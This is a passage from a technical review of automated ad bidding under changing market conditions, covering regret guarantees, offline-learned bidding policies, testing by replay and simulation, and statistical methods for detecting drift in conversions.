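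Larger errors in the plan did not always mean larger losses. When the plan allowed for 25% of the jump instead of 50%, the average loss fell from 7.7% to 4.8%. The results also depended on the first guess for μ. When it was 0 or 0.1, spending the budget evenly beat the ideal plan. It is therefore uncertain how useful a half-right forecast would be in practice.

### Adjusting the settings on an ad platform

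Many advertisers never see individual auctions. They choose settings such as a budget or a target cost per conversion, and the platform reports the results. *Online Ad Procurement in Non-stationary Autobidding Worlds* (Liang, Lu and Zhou, 2023) studies how an algorithm could adjust these settings from one campaign to the next. The method changes the settings slightly at random and uses the results to estimate which direction is better. It runs several step sizes side by side and gives more weight to those that have done well. If the campaign comes close to breaking a constraint, the method switches permanently to a safe setting, such as a budget of zero.

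The proofs assume that results respond smoothly to the settings, with diminishing returns, and that the safe setting satisfies every constraint with room to spare. T now counts campaigns, and the bounds on regret, ignoring logarithms, depend on how conditions change:

- conditions drawn from one fixed distribution: O(T^(3/4))
- the same, except for δ abnormal periods: O(T^(3/4) + δ)
- a cycle that repeats every q periods: O(T^(3/4) + q√T)
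- random fluctuations that fade within about k periods: O(T^(3/4) + k√T)
- arbitrary changes: a guaranteed share of the best possible result, with no bound that shrinks relative to T

The same algorithm achieves all five without being told which case applies. The share guaranteed in the last case depends on how much room the safe setting leaves within the constraints. If the worst possible breach of a constraint is four times that room, the guaranteed share is a fifth.

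With one campaign a day for a year, T^(3/4) is about 84, so if we ignore the constants, learning may lose up to 84 days' worth of conversions even in a stable year. A two-week disruption adds 14 days, which is tolerable. But if conditions change permanently in the middle of the year, about 182 days count as abnormal, because the bound is defined relative to a single normal state. Liang and colleagues cite a lower bound that also grows with δ, so a better algorithm would not remove this term.

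One advantage of the method over the pacing loop is that it responds to conversions. In the $1,000 example, it would detect the drop from 25 sales to 17 once the delayed conversions had arrived.

### Comparing the bidder with a less demanding benchmark

Braverman and colleagues get a guarantee by using a weaker benchmark, comparing the bidder only with strategies whose total spending never runs more than D ahead of or behind a planned schedule. With F such strategies to choose from, regret is at most O(D√(log F) + √(T log F)), and no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The guarantee holds however values and prices change, but the bidder has to learn after each auction what every option would have earned.

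A sudden jump does not weaken this bound, and an extension also covers strategies that spend less than the schedule, such as pausing. But an airline that should have saved most of its spring budget for the summer gets no useful guarantee, because its best strategy's spending would have fallen far behind any even schedule, making D proportional to T.

The benchmark in *Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (2022) is a series of multipliers, each of which would have spent the planned amount at that moment. Braverman and colleagues explain that the resulting bound depends on how far those multipliers move in total. When the price falls from $1.60 to $1.20, the ideal multiplier μ rises from 0.25 to 0.67, and this change adds to the bound only once, however long the new price lasts. By contrast, the bound for a plan learned from last week's auctions grows with every auction until the plan is based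 on the new price. The benchmark's drawback is that it must also spend evenly, so it doesn't measure how well the bidder times its spending.

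## Bidding policies learned from logs and how they are tested

The pacing loop adjusts its bids using a formula that engineers wrote. Many newer bidders instead use a policy learned from records of past campaigns. Such a policy can pick up patterns that the loop ignores, such as clicks getting cheaper late in the evening, which makes it worth saving some of the budget until then. But the patterns it learns are those of the period the records cover.

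### A day of bidding as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning treats bidding as a series of decisions, each of which affects the options left for the next. Su, Huo and colleagues (2024), in *AuctionNet*, present a simulated ad market, built with Alibaba, for testing such bidders. They divide a day of advertising into 48 steps. *Auto-Bidding with Disentangled Advertiser Profiles and Train-Free Adaptation* (2026) describes the problem in the same terms:

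- The state is what the bidder knows at the start of a step, such as the remaining budget, the remaining time and its results so far.
- The action is a multiplier, α, that sets every bid in the step. If α is $50, a click with a predicted conversion rate of 4% gets a bid of $2.00.
- The reward is the value of everything the bidder wins in that step.

The best policy has the highest total reward over the whole day. The budget is a hard limit, because bidding stops when the money is gone. A target cost per conversion usually enters as a penalty. AuctionNet's competition score is:

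score = conversions × min(1, (target cost / actual cost per conversion)²)

In the $1,000 example from the previous section, the bidder bought 25 conversions at $40 each. With a target of $50 per conversion, that scores 25. When the conversion rate halved, the bidder got 12.5 conversions at $80 each from the same budget, which scores 4.9.

### Why logs are a poor guide to a changed market

Learning by trial and error costs money, so engineers mostly train policies offline, on logs. These logs don't show what would have happened with a bid that nobody made.

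Suppose the logs come from months in which α stayed between $40 and $60. A lockdown cuts the true conversion rate from 4% to 1%, but the conversion model keeps predicting 4%. The right bid is now $0.50, which requires an α of $12.50, and the logs contain no results for a multiplier that low. A program that estimates the value of every possible action has to extrapolate, and it tends to overestimate actions that are missing from the logs. Implicit Q-learning, a common offline method, avoids this by evaluating only actions that occur in the logs. This is sensible in a stable market, but after the lockdown the method keeps α near $50.

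Even ordinary differences between campaigns can be large. *On the Role of Language Representations in Auto-Bidding* (2026) divides AuctionNet's logs into three subsets and finds an average multiplier of about 81 in one and about 8 in the other two. It warns that a policy may fail when moved from one subset to another without rescaling.

A policy's own mistakes can also lead it into unfamiliar states. In *Auto-bidding in real-time auctions via Oracle Imitation Learning*, Chiappa and Wang (2024) trained a policy to imitate an "oracle", an algorithm that is given the whole day's auctions in advance and calculates nearly the best bids. One version of the policy learned only from situations in the logs. Another placed its own bids in a simulator, so it also learned how to continue after a bad bid. With no change to the market, the version trained only on logged situations scored 9% lower than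 the other on one dataset and 11% lower on a second.

Decision transformers, a different kind of offline bidder, use the type of neural network behind language models to continue a sequence of states, actions and "returns-to-go". The return-to-go is the total reward from the current step to the end of the day. In training, the model learns from the logs which action followed each combination of state and return-to-go. Engineers then enter the return they want, and the model produces the action that went with such a return in the past.

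Suppose it is noon, the bidder has $500 left and clicks cost $1.60. The engineers request a return of 12 more conversions, which $500 normally buys. If the conversion rate has halved, $500 buys about six. The requested return is then unattainable, and the model outputs a bid multiplier learned from the market before the change.

*TUGB* (2026) identifies changes in auctions as a weakness of these bidders. It adds a market model that estimates its own uncertainty, and it penalises plans that depend on uncertain forecasts. This should reduce risky bids in unfamiliar conditions, but after a shock familiar bids can be just as risky.

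### Forecasting how the market responds

Yang, Zuo and Kim (2026), in *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling*, leave the choice of bid to a calculation and train a model only to forecast the market. From the day's history, their generative response model (GRM) predicts how many ad opportunities remain and, for every possible α, the average cost and value per opportunity. A controller then finds two multipliers:

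- α_B, at which predicted spending uses up the remaining budget
- α_C, at which the predicted cost per conversion for the whole day equals the target

It applies the lower of the two and repeats the calculation at every step.

For example, an advertiser has a daily budget of $1,000 and a target of $50 per conversion. By noon, the bidder has spent $400 on 10 conversions. The model predicts that an α of $50 would spend the remaining $600 and bring 16 more. The day's average cost would be about $38 per conversion, which is below the target, but a higher multiplier would exceed the budget. The controller therefore sets α to $50.

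Suppose the conversion rate has halved overnight, so the first $400 has brought only five conversions. If the model still predicts 16 for the afternoon, the expected average cost per conversion is $1,000/21, or about $48. That is within the target, so α stays at $50. The afternoon brings eight conversions, and the actual average is $77. The model receives the morning's poor results and may lower its forecast, but it can only have learned from the logs how poor mornings continued in the past.

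Yang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the possible overspending grows in proportion to the forecast errors. Errors in the cost curve add to it in every auction. Errors in the traffic forecast do less harm because the controller keeps replanning, and with steady traffic their effect grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The method is therefore better protected against a surge in visitors than against a change in what a given bid buys.

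GRM had an average score of 33.88 across seven AuctionNet periods, 7.8% higher than the best existing method, which scored 31.43. A plain decision transformer scored 30.81. GRM came first in five of the seven periods. A version of GRM that forecast only the current step scored 31.14, so most of the advantage came from forecasting later steps.

The advantage also depended on accurate forecasts. Among ten saved versions of the model, the best had a validation loss (error on held-out data) of 0.96. Versions with a loss above 1.04 scored below 30 on average, lower than the decision transformer.

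### Richer rivals and a tighter target

Yang and colleagues then gave the competing bidders 10% larger budgets and, in a separate test, cut the target cost per conversion by 20%. They compared GRM with a decision transformer and with FTRL, a reactive pacing controller of the kind common in industry.

| Bidder | Normal score | Drop with richer rivals | Drop with tighter target | Constraint violations, normal | Constraint violations, shifted |
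|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 33.51 | 7.2% | 5.0% | 6.5% | 9.8% |
| FTRL | 29.83 | 9.0% | 6.9% | 8.2% | 15.3% |
| Decision transformer | 31.24 | 22.6% | 13.9% | 10.8% | 28.7% |

In normal conditions, the decision transformer beat the reactive controller, a simple loop that had learned nothing from logs. When rivals' budgets rose by 10%, the transformer's result fell to about 24.2 and the controller's only to 27.1, so the controller was the better choice.

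The percentages include both bidders' errors and losses that no bidder could avoid. When rivals have more money, clicks cost more, and even a perfect bidder gets fewer of them. A tighter target also rules out some purchases. Comparing the three bidders is therefore more informative than looking at any single drop.

Both changes are mild compared with 2020, when prices in Spain fell by 40%. The test also made competition stronger, whereas it mostly weakened that spring. The controller receives the tighter target and can use it at once, so that change is not unexpected. The halved conversion rate in the $1,000 example lowers the competition score by 80%.

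The changes also last for whole episodes. If rivals have more money from the first step, every result that day reflects the new market. If a shock came at noon, the policy would already have spent half its budget on the old plan, and most of its history would come from before the shock.

### Training on the worst plausible days

Instead of waiting for unfamiliar days, engineers can invent some for training. Wang, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Constrained Bidding via Minimax Regret Optimization with Causality-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, do this with Alibaba's logs. For each logged day, they calculate the best bids in hindsight. They also train a model to summarise the day's hidden conditions, such as rivals' behaviour, in a set of numbers, ω. Training then alternates between two steps:

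1. A "teacher" program changes ω to increase the regret of the current policy, with a penalty for moving far from the logged day.
2. A "learner" program improves the policy on the altered days.

In symbols, with π for the policy and P for the distribution of days:

minimise over π the maximum over P of the average regret(π, ω)

The distribution P must stay within a certain Wasserstein distance of the logged days. This approach resembles distributionally robust bidding, but it limits regret over a whole day of bids instead of guaranteeing a profit in one auction.

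The policy also learns from the hindsight bids, but copying them directly can mislead it. Wang and colleagues give the example of an exchange that begins to charge more than the second price. The best bids in hindsight are then low, and a policy that copies them learns to bid low even on exchanges where the pricing rule has not changed. Their full method therefore estimates the hidden conditions from the day's results so far, then imitates the bids that suited those conditions.

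The test used 80 days of logs, split into the first 60 and the last 20 because the two periods visibly differed. Bidders were trained on 30 of the first 60 days and tested on the other 30 and on the last 20. A bidder's score is the share of the best possible value it obtained, and a day counts as zero if the return on spending fell more than 2% below its minimum. The figures are medians over 20 runs.

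| Method | Days from the same period | Last 20 days |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training with conditional imitation (full method) | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Worst-case training alone | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Worst-case training with plain imitation | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| CBRL (reinforcement learning on logged days) | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| USCB (reinforcement learning on logged days) | 0.59 | 0 |
| Cross-entropy method (random search for a good multiplier) | 0.42 | 0 |
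| PID controller (reactive feedback) | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The first four methods score almost equally well on days from the training period. Their scores differ clearly only on the later days, so a test on randomly held-out days would not have shown the difference. The full method kept about two thirds of its score, while CBRL kept less than a quarter. The reactive controller scored low on the training-period days but lost only 12% on the later ones, where it beat every learned policy except the full method. It was also stable in AuctionNet.

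Worst-case training alone scored only slightly more than CBRL on the later days. Estimating the day's conditions before choosing a bid brought the larger gain. This is encouraging for sudden changes because a bidder can do it while the market is changing. But the test used only one split of one company's logs, and even the best method lost more than half of the achievable value. The teacher also explores only conditions close to those of the logged days, and a shock as large as a pandemic might fall far outside them.

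### A bidder that assumes no fixed distribution

An adversarial bandit algorithm does not assume that tomorrow will resemble today. It repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions and observes only the reward of the one it chose. Its performance guarantee holds even if an opponent sets the rewards. *Learning Optimal Bidding Strategy* (Provodin, Joudioux and Duryev, 2023) describes such a bidder at Zalando, a European fashion retailer that buys search ads from Google.

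The algorithm, Batch EXP3, keeps a score X for each of 14 possible bids between 1 and 40 cents, separately for every product. Every three hours it draws a bid at random, with a probability π proportional to e^(ηX), where η is the learning rate. Once a day it updates the scores from delayed results. For each three-hour round:

- a bid that it did not place gains 1
- the bid that it placed gains 1 − (1 − r)/π

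Here r is the profit within two days, rescaled to between 0 and 1. Dividing by π corrects for the algorithm trying some bids less often than others, so on average each bid's score grows by its true r.

The rule can be unstable. At the start, each of the 14 bids has a probability of 1/14. If a bid earns a middling r of 0.5, its score changes by 1 − 7 = −6, while every untried bid gains 1. One such round cuts the bid's odds against an untried bid by a factor of about 1,100 with η = 1, but only 2 with η = 0.1. Zalando began with η = 1 on 16 December 2022, saw erratic behaviour and restarted the test on 30 December with η = 0.1. The instability was worse because sales are rare. For one product, the rule moved to high bids after five or six days and kept choosing them although they lost money, because it had already penalised the other bids.

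The test covered 180 clothing products in one large European country and ran until 29 January 2023. From 5 January, two-day profit trended strongly upward. Revenue fell, but costs fell by more, mainly because the algorithm cut its bids on unprofitable products. Provodin and colleagues describe no control group, and demand for clothing changes between December and January anyway, so it is unclear how much of the rise the algorithm caused. They suspect that it stopped trying higher bids too early for products with little traffic.

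For n products, T rounds, K possible bids, q rounds per update and a delay of Δ, the guarantee is:

regret ≤ O(n√(qTK log K) + nΔ)

The average loss per round shrinks over time whatever the market does, but this loss is again measured only against the best fixed choice in hindsight, which here is a single bid for each product.

Suppose there are only two bids. For 25 days, or 200 rounds, bid A earns 0.1 more per round than bid B, so its score is ahead by about 20. With η = 0.1, the algorithm then chooses A 88% of the time. Then the market changes and B earns 0.1 more per round than A. B's score takes another 25 days to catch up, and until then the algorithm still chooses A more often. Both bids earn the same total over the 50 days, so the algorithm does about as well as the best single bid despite this delay. Resetting the scores on the day of the change would have made the algorithm equally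 likely to choose either bid, but somebody would have had to notice the change that day.

### Replay, simulators and live tests

The cheapest way to test a bidder is to replay a log of past auctions. A program replaces the bidder's recorded bids with new ones and works out which auctions the bidder would have won. Chiappa and Wang test their policy this way. They state the main assumption, that the other advertisers' bids stay as recorded, and consider it reasonable in large auctions, where one bidder has little influence.

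The assumption that rivals' bids stay as logged is less reasonable when everybody reacts to the same event. In an earlier example, the highest competing bids were spread evenly between $1.20 and $2.80. If the value of a click drops to $1.00, a bidder that lowers its bid to $1.00 wins nothing in a replay. In the real market, rivals with the same problem might also halve their bids, so that the highest ones fall between $0.60 and $1.40, and the $1.00 bid would win half the auctions.

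Replay also needs prices and outcomes for auctions that the original bidder may have lost. Wang and colleagues obtained these by bidding as high as possible while collecting data. Few companies could afford to do that for long, and outbidding everyone may have changed how rivals behaved.

Simulators let competing bidders respond to the policy being tested. In AuctionNet, a generative network modelled on Alibaba's data produces artificial ad opportunities, and 48 automated bidders of several types compete for them. The published dataset contains 21 periods with about 10 million opportunities and more than 500 million records. A 2024 competition with over 1,500 teams also used the environment.

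AuctionNet has one serious gap as a shock test, because Su and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that predicted click and conversion rates are accurate. As published, it can't show what happens when a bidder relies on a predicted conversion rate of 4% and only 2% of clicks convert.

AuctionNet's realism is also uncertain in places. Su and colleagues report some biases in the generated data, and one of their checks compares a mean squared error with a standard deviation, which are in different units. For the value of impressions by category, the reported error is 0.00496 and the standard deviation is 0.00573. The square root of that error is 0.07, about twelve times the standard deviation, although the reported figures may already be square roots. *AIGB-R1* (2026) builds an interactive version of AuctionNet and checks it by replaying complete sequences of bids and comparing the results with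 AuctionNet's records. This confirms that one simulator reproduces the other, but it doesn't show that either matches a real market.

A live experiment, such as Meituan's test of bid shading, avoids these problems because the rivals, clicks and purchases are real. But it measures performance only during the weeks it runs, and testers can't plan for those weeks to include a pandemic.

### What a pandemic-sized test would contain

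None of these tests combines a large shock, a start in the middle of a campaign and a wrong conversion forecast, but some studies cover one of these. *A3M* (2026) tests mid-campaign changes by making simulated rivals switch strategies after 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps. Its bidder recovers quickly each time, while one that estimates the market once and then commits to a strategy keeps falling further behind. *Certified Boost Design for Quality-Aware Auto-Bidding* (2025) tests a large shock by doubling the strongest rival's bid in a replay. However, it evaluates a rule for running the auction, not a bidder, and limits its claim to that one disturbance.

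A test modelled on 2020 would need several further features:

- The shock arrives unannounced, partway through a run that lasts for months. Some changes take weeks, as the price fall in Spain did, and part of the shock reverses by summer.
- True conversion rates move separately from predicted ones. They halve for some products and double for others, because a test with falling demand alone would favour any bidder that always bids low.
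- Conversions arrive after hours, days or weeks, and the delay itself lengthens in some runs.
- Rivals leave, return and change their bids in response to one another.
- The conversion model, the bid landscape and the policy retrain on their usual schedules during the run, since part of the question is how fast they recover.

The results should include each bidder's profit as a share of the best possible in hindsight, how long it took to recover and how often it missed its target. The comparison should include a fixed multiplier and a plain pacing loop, because reactive controllers held up better than most learned policies in both shift tests. Each bidder should also be tested on a period without a shock, to show how much its protection reduces performance in normal times.

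A platform that kept its logs from 2020 could run a simpler test today by training each bidder on data up to February and replaying the auctions from March onwards. Since the platform runs the auctions, it has the losing bids as well as the winning ones. The recorded bids would not change in response to the new bidder, but they would reflect how real advertisers behaved in a pandemic.

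## Detecting that conditions have changed

Some of the remedies discussed so far, such as resetting an algorithm's scores, work only if somebody notices the change. Evidence of a change can appear in the model's inputs, its predictions and the outcomes. Inputs and predictions are available immediately. Outcomes take days or weeks to arrive, but only they show whether the bids are wrong.

### Inputs

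The simplest check compares the current mix of clicks with the mix in the training data. The exercise shop from the first section gets half its clicks from computers. At 1,000 clicks a day, it gets about 42 an hour. If the computer share jumps to 80%, one hour of clicks is enough to detect the change, because 80% is about 3.9 standard deviations above the old share for a sample of that size.

Statisticians call such a comparison a two-sample test. Two common ones are:

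- Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS), for quantities such as the number of days before a flight: D = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|, where F(z) is the share of values up to z
- chi-squared, for categories such as devices: X² = Σ (O − E)² / E, where O is the count in a category and E is the count expected if nothing has changed

Each test gives a p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. An engineer who tests 50 features at the 5% level will often see a false alarm, so the usual Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.1% here.

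Large samples cause a different problem, because a test can reject stability over a change that hardly matters. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from credit scoring in which the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50% to 50.5%. The KS test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%. Verizon Media's bidding platform received 200 billion requests a day, so it reached 100,000 in less than a twentieth of a second.

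Banks therefore prefer to measure the size of the change, usually with the population stability index:

PSI = Σ (Pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(Pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the old share of category j and Pⱼ is the new one. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change and a PSI above 0.25 means a substantial change. The move from 50% to 50.5% gives a PSI of 0.0001.

The rule ignores sample size, though. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (2022) uses the result that, when there is no real change, PSI / (1/n + 1/m) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with B − 1 degrees of freedom, where n and m are the sample sizes and B is the number of categories. With ten categories and 100 clicks in each sample, the PSI exceeds 0.25 about one time in five by chance. The index also becomes infinite when a category is missing from one of the samples, as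 du Pisanie and colleagues point out. A search term that nobody used before the pandemic would have this effect.

A change in inputs, even when measured correctly, is a poor guide to whether the bids are still right. When the exercise shop's share of computers rises from 50% to 80%, the PSI is 0.42, although every bid is still right. When the airline's customers search for its name to get refunds instead of flights, the PSI can be zero while the value of a click collapses. Banks accept these weaknesses because their outcomes take so long to arrive, but an advertiser has less reason to act on inputs alone.

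### Predictions

The conversion model turns all the features of a click into one number, and engineers can compare that number's current distribution with its distribution in the training period. This is as quick as testing inputs, and it gives most weight to the features that the model uses. Comparing the whole distribution is best, because two changes can cancel out in the average.

In *Failing Loudly*, an early comparison of such methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) altered sets of images, for example by adding noise, rotating them or removing some images of one class. They then tested for a difference in the raw inputs, in several compressed versions of those inputs and in a classifier's outputs. Testing each of the classifier's outputs separately, with the Bonferroni correction, worked best overall. It detected 47% of the shifts from 100 images and 79% from 10,000, compared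 with 36% and 72% for the raw inputs.

The size of the shift mattered more than the detection method. Given 1,000 images, the best method detected 96% of large shifts but only 40% of small ones. It also detected only 40% of the cases in which one class had become rarer, the test most similar to a fall in conversions. Some of the shifts it detected were harmless, such as a change in the angle of photographed objects that left the classifier as accurate as before. Rabanser and colleagues suggest identifying the harmful shifts by obtaining the true labels of the most unusual new examples, but an advertiser can't do that until the conversions arrive.

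### Estimating label shift without outcomes

Under one strong assumption, predictions can reveal the new conversion rate before any conversions arrive. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, assume label shift, so that buyers still look like earlier buyers and non-buyers like earlier non-buyers. The frequencies of the model's predictions can then change only because the mix of buyers and non-buyers has changed. The estimate is:

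w = C⁻¹ × μ

C is a table of how often each prediction occurred with each outcome in the old data, μ lists how often each prediction occurs now, and w is the factor by which each outcome has become more or less common.

In the exercise shop, the model gives computers a high prediction and phones a low one. Computers accounted for 75% of past buyers and 48.96% of past non-buyers. If q is the current conversion rate, then:

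share of high predictions = 0.75 × q + 0.4896 × (1 − q)

At the old conversion rate of 4%, 50% of clicks get a high prediction. If 51.04% do today, the equation gives a conversion rate q of 8%, double the old rate.

Doubling sales therefore changes the share of high predictions by only about one percentage point. With 1,000 clicks, chance alone changes the share by about 1.6 points, which makes the estimated conversion rate uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. With 100,000 clicks, the estimate is still uncertain by 0.6 points. Lipton and colleagues prove that their error bound grows as the model gets worse at telling the outcomes apart, and device type alone is a poor way to tell buyers from non-buyers.

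The assumption can cause larger errors than the noise. If computers rise to 51.04% of clicks through covariate shift, the formula gives a conversion rate of 8%, but the true rate is 4.04% and the bids should not change. The predictions don't show which kind of shift has occurred. If the share of computers reaches 80%, however, the formula gives an impossible conversion rate of 119%, which shows that the assumption is false. Lipton and colleagues have medical diagnosis in mind, where a disease causes the symptoms. A purchase doesn't cause the search or the choice of device that came before it, so the assumption has weaker support in advertising.

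### Observed against predicted conversions

The direct check is to add up the predicted conversion rates, pᵢ, of all the clicks bought and compare the total with the conversions that occurred:

- calibration ratio = observed conversions / Σ pᵢ
- gap in standard deviations = (observed conversions − Σ pᵢ) / √(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

Suppose a campaign buys 1,000 clicks a day with a predicted conversion rate of 4%. The model predicts 40 conversions, with a standard deviation of 6.2. If only 20 occur, the ratio of actual to predicted conversions is 0.5 and the shortfall is 3.2 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a shortfall that large on fewer than one day in a thousand.

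These are final counts, however. Suppose that half of the conversions arrive within a day of the click, which is faster than in the earlier example of delayed feedback. The first day's count is then 10 against an expected 20, a gap of 2.3 standard deviations, and a shortfall that large occurs by chance about one day in a hundred. With 100 clicks a day, even the final count of 2 against an expected 4 is weak evidence of a change, because two or fewer conversions would occur on nearly one day in four if the model were still calibrated.

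The ratio is often below one in normal times, because a bidder tends to win the clicks it has overestimated. In the earlier example of noisy forecasts, the ratio would be 4% / 4.6%, or 0.87. *Calibration Matters* (Fan, Si and Zhang, 2022) points out that covariate shift makes this bias worse. A monitor should therefore compare the ratio with its usual level.

A single ratio for the whole campaign can also hide large errors. Suppose the exercise shop gets 500 clicks from computers and 500 from phones. Computer clicks used to convert at 6% and phone clicks at 2%, but both now convert at 4%. The total is still 40 conversions, so the ratio is still 1. But the bidder offers $3.00 for computer clicks and $1.00 for phone clicks, when $2.00 would be right for both. Engineers therefore need to monitor the ratio by device, region and product, although each group then has fewer conversions.

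Ordinary measures of accuracy can improve even when a model's predictions have become wrong. If the true conversion rate falls from 4% to 2% and the model keeps predicting 4%, its bids will be twice what they should be. Yet its log loss, a standard measure of error for probabilities, falls from 0.168 to 0.104, because clicks that don't convert are easy to predict and there are now more of them.

### Accumulating evidence from day to day

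A test on one day's results ignores the days before. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the shortfalls. If gₜ is the shortfall on day t in standard deviations, then:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + gₜ − k), with an alarm when Sₜ exceeds h

The allowance k keeps small fluctuations from adding up, and h sets how much evidence an alarm requires. In the campaign with 1,000 clicks a day, the first-day counts give a shortfall of 2.26 every day. With the common choices k = 0.5 and h = 5, S rises to 1.8, 3.5 and 5.3, so the alarm comes after three days of clicks.

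The table shows when the alarm goes off if conversions run at exactly half the expected number from day 1. In this example, half of the remaining buyers purchase each day, so nearly all have bought within a week.

| Clicks a day | Conversions counted | Expected | Observed | Shortfall | Days of clicks needed | Day of the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Within a day | 20 | 10 | 2.3 | 3 | 4 |
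| 1,000 | Within a week | 40 | 20 | 3.2 | 2 | 9 |
| 100 | Within a day | 2 | 1 | 0.7 | 24 | 25 |
| 100 | Within a week | 4 | 2 | 1.0 | 10 | 17 |

For the large campaign, the alarm comes sooner with the incomplete first-day counts. The small campaign does better with counts taken after a week, because it needs as many conversions as possible to detect a change.

The Page-Hinkley test is similar but replaces the expected value with the average so far:

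mₜ = Σ (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ − δ), with an alarm when mₜ rises more than λ above its lowest value

Here xᵢ is the share of day i's clicks that did not convert, x̄ᵢ is the average of these shares up to that day, and δ and λ correspond to k and h. The test needs no forecast, but if conversions decline slowly, x̄ᵢ rises too, which hides part of the change.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, keeps a window of recent results and tries many ways of splitting it into an older and a newer part. It gives an alarm, and drops the older data, if the averages of the two parts differ by more than:

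√((2/m) × σ² × ln(2n/δ)) + (2/(3m)) × ln(2n/δ)

Here, n is the number of results in the window, σ² is their variance, δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and 1/m is the sum of one over each part's size. If the window holds 30,000 clicks that converted at 4%, the rate drops to 2%, and δ is 5%, ADWIN needs about 3,900 new clicks to detect the drop. That takes four days, plus the wait for their conversions. Giving ADWIN the difference between outcome and prediction for each click is better than giving it the outcome alone, because a harmless change in the mix of devices also moves the overall conversion rate.

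### How the detectors compare

Two benchmarks from 2026 test these methods on many datasets, though neither uses advertising data. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) tests ten detectors with their default settings on 16 datasets. No detector was best on every measure. ADWIN detected the most changes and was among the fastest, but it was prone to false alarms. Page-Hinkley and DDM, which monitors a model's error rate, gave fewer false alarms but reacted more slowly.

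Results also depended on the model the detector monitored. On one stream with gradual change, DDM averaged about 238,000 records between false alarms with one simple classifier, but only about 1,400 with a decision tree. An engineer can't assume that a detector's published false-alarm rate will hold for a different conversion model.

In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets into which they had inserted artificial changes. Before testing on each dataset, they tuned the detectors on the other six. SEED, STEPD and ABCD, which compare recent results with older ones, did best overall. Page-Hinkley was among the worst even after tuning, whereas Iovine and colleagues found its overall score competitive. The two benchmarks differ in data, settings and scoring, so their rankings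 are a weak basis for choosing a detector for conversions.

A more dependable result is that detectors without access to outcomes miss changes in them. A version of ABCD that monitors only inputs ranked first on every dataset when features abruptly swapped places, but its average rank was 13.1 out of 14 when the labels changed. Most detectors also did worse on gradual changes than on abrupt ones.

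Changes are easier to detect in both benchmarks than in an ad campaign. Cerqueira and colleagues assume that every outcome is available immediately, and they shuffle the original records, which removes daily and weekly patterns that could cause false alarms. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, measured the effect of late outcome labels. His detector needed about 1,300 records to find a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. It needed 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 records late and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 records late, so the full label delay carried over to detection.

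Oda's method also tries to identify the type of change. One classifier guesses from the features alone whether a record comes from the old period or the new one. Another makes the same guess with the outcome as well. If the outcome improves the guess, the relation between features and outcome has changed. With Z for the period, the method splits the total difference into two amounts of information:

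I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

The first term on the right measures the change in inputs, and the second measures the change in P(y|x). Only the first would be above zero for the exercise shop with more computers, and only the second for the airline with the refund searches. If the old and new inputs barely overlap, as they would for a product that nobody searched for in February 2020, the method reports that it can't compare them, which is a sensible result.

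In 40 runs on artificial data, the method raised no false alarms, missed no changes and never misidentified the type of change. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%. The test was also carried out by the method's sole author. Rare conversions would probably make the second term much harder to estimate.

### False alarms across thousands of campaigns

A platform with 10,000 campaigns can't investigate every unusual day. If daily results roughly follow a normal curve, an alarm set at two standard deviations below the forecast would go off falsely about 230 times a day. Setting it at three would reduce that to about 14, but would also delay the detection of real changes. The campaign with 1,000 clicks, whose first-day conversions have halved, would fall below the lower threshold on only about 13% of days, so the alarm would take about eight days on average.

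CUSUM offers a better compromise. The table uses a standard approximation for the false alarms, and first-day counts for the delay after conversions halve.

| Threshold h | False alarms a day in 10,000 campaigns | Days of clicks needed at 1,000 a day | Days of clicks needed at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 30 | 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 11 | 3 | 24 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 5 | 38 |

Raising h from 5 to 8 removes about 95% of the false alarms but delays detection by another two days for the large campaign and another two weeks for the small one. In the running example, a click is worth $1.00 after the fall and costs $1.60, so the extra delay costs the large campaign about $1,200 and the small one about $840. A false alarm that halves the large campaign's bids while clicks are still worth $2.00 could also lose the campaign the full $400 of profit it normally makes in a day.

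Pooling data from small campaigns reduces the delay in detecting a change. Ten campaigns with 100 clicks each provide as much evidence as one with 1,000, so a final count of 20 conversions when 40 were expected is again 3.2 standard deviations short. This works only if the campaigns change in the same direction. If conversions halve for five travel campaigns and rise by half for five games campaigns, the total is still 40. A pool should therefore contain only campaigns that the same event is likely to affect in the same way.

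*Finding Needle in a Million Metrics* (Zhou and Shariat, 2016) describes a monitor that pools results across campaigns at Turn, a company that bought ads for many advertisers. The monitor keeps only campaigns whose hourly pattern resembles that of the day or week before, groups them by targeting method or type of media, and adds up their results. It then compares each hour's total with the same hour a week earlier and raises an alarm if the total has fallen by an unusually large amount.

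Over three months that included four incidents, the monitor flagged 157 of the 160 abnormal hours and gave 12 false alarms, so 92.9% of its alarms were correct. The three missed hours were near the start of incidents. This is good evidence that pooling works in a live system, but many of the abnormal hours belong to the same few incidents. At least two of the four incidents were programming errors, and none was a market shock.

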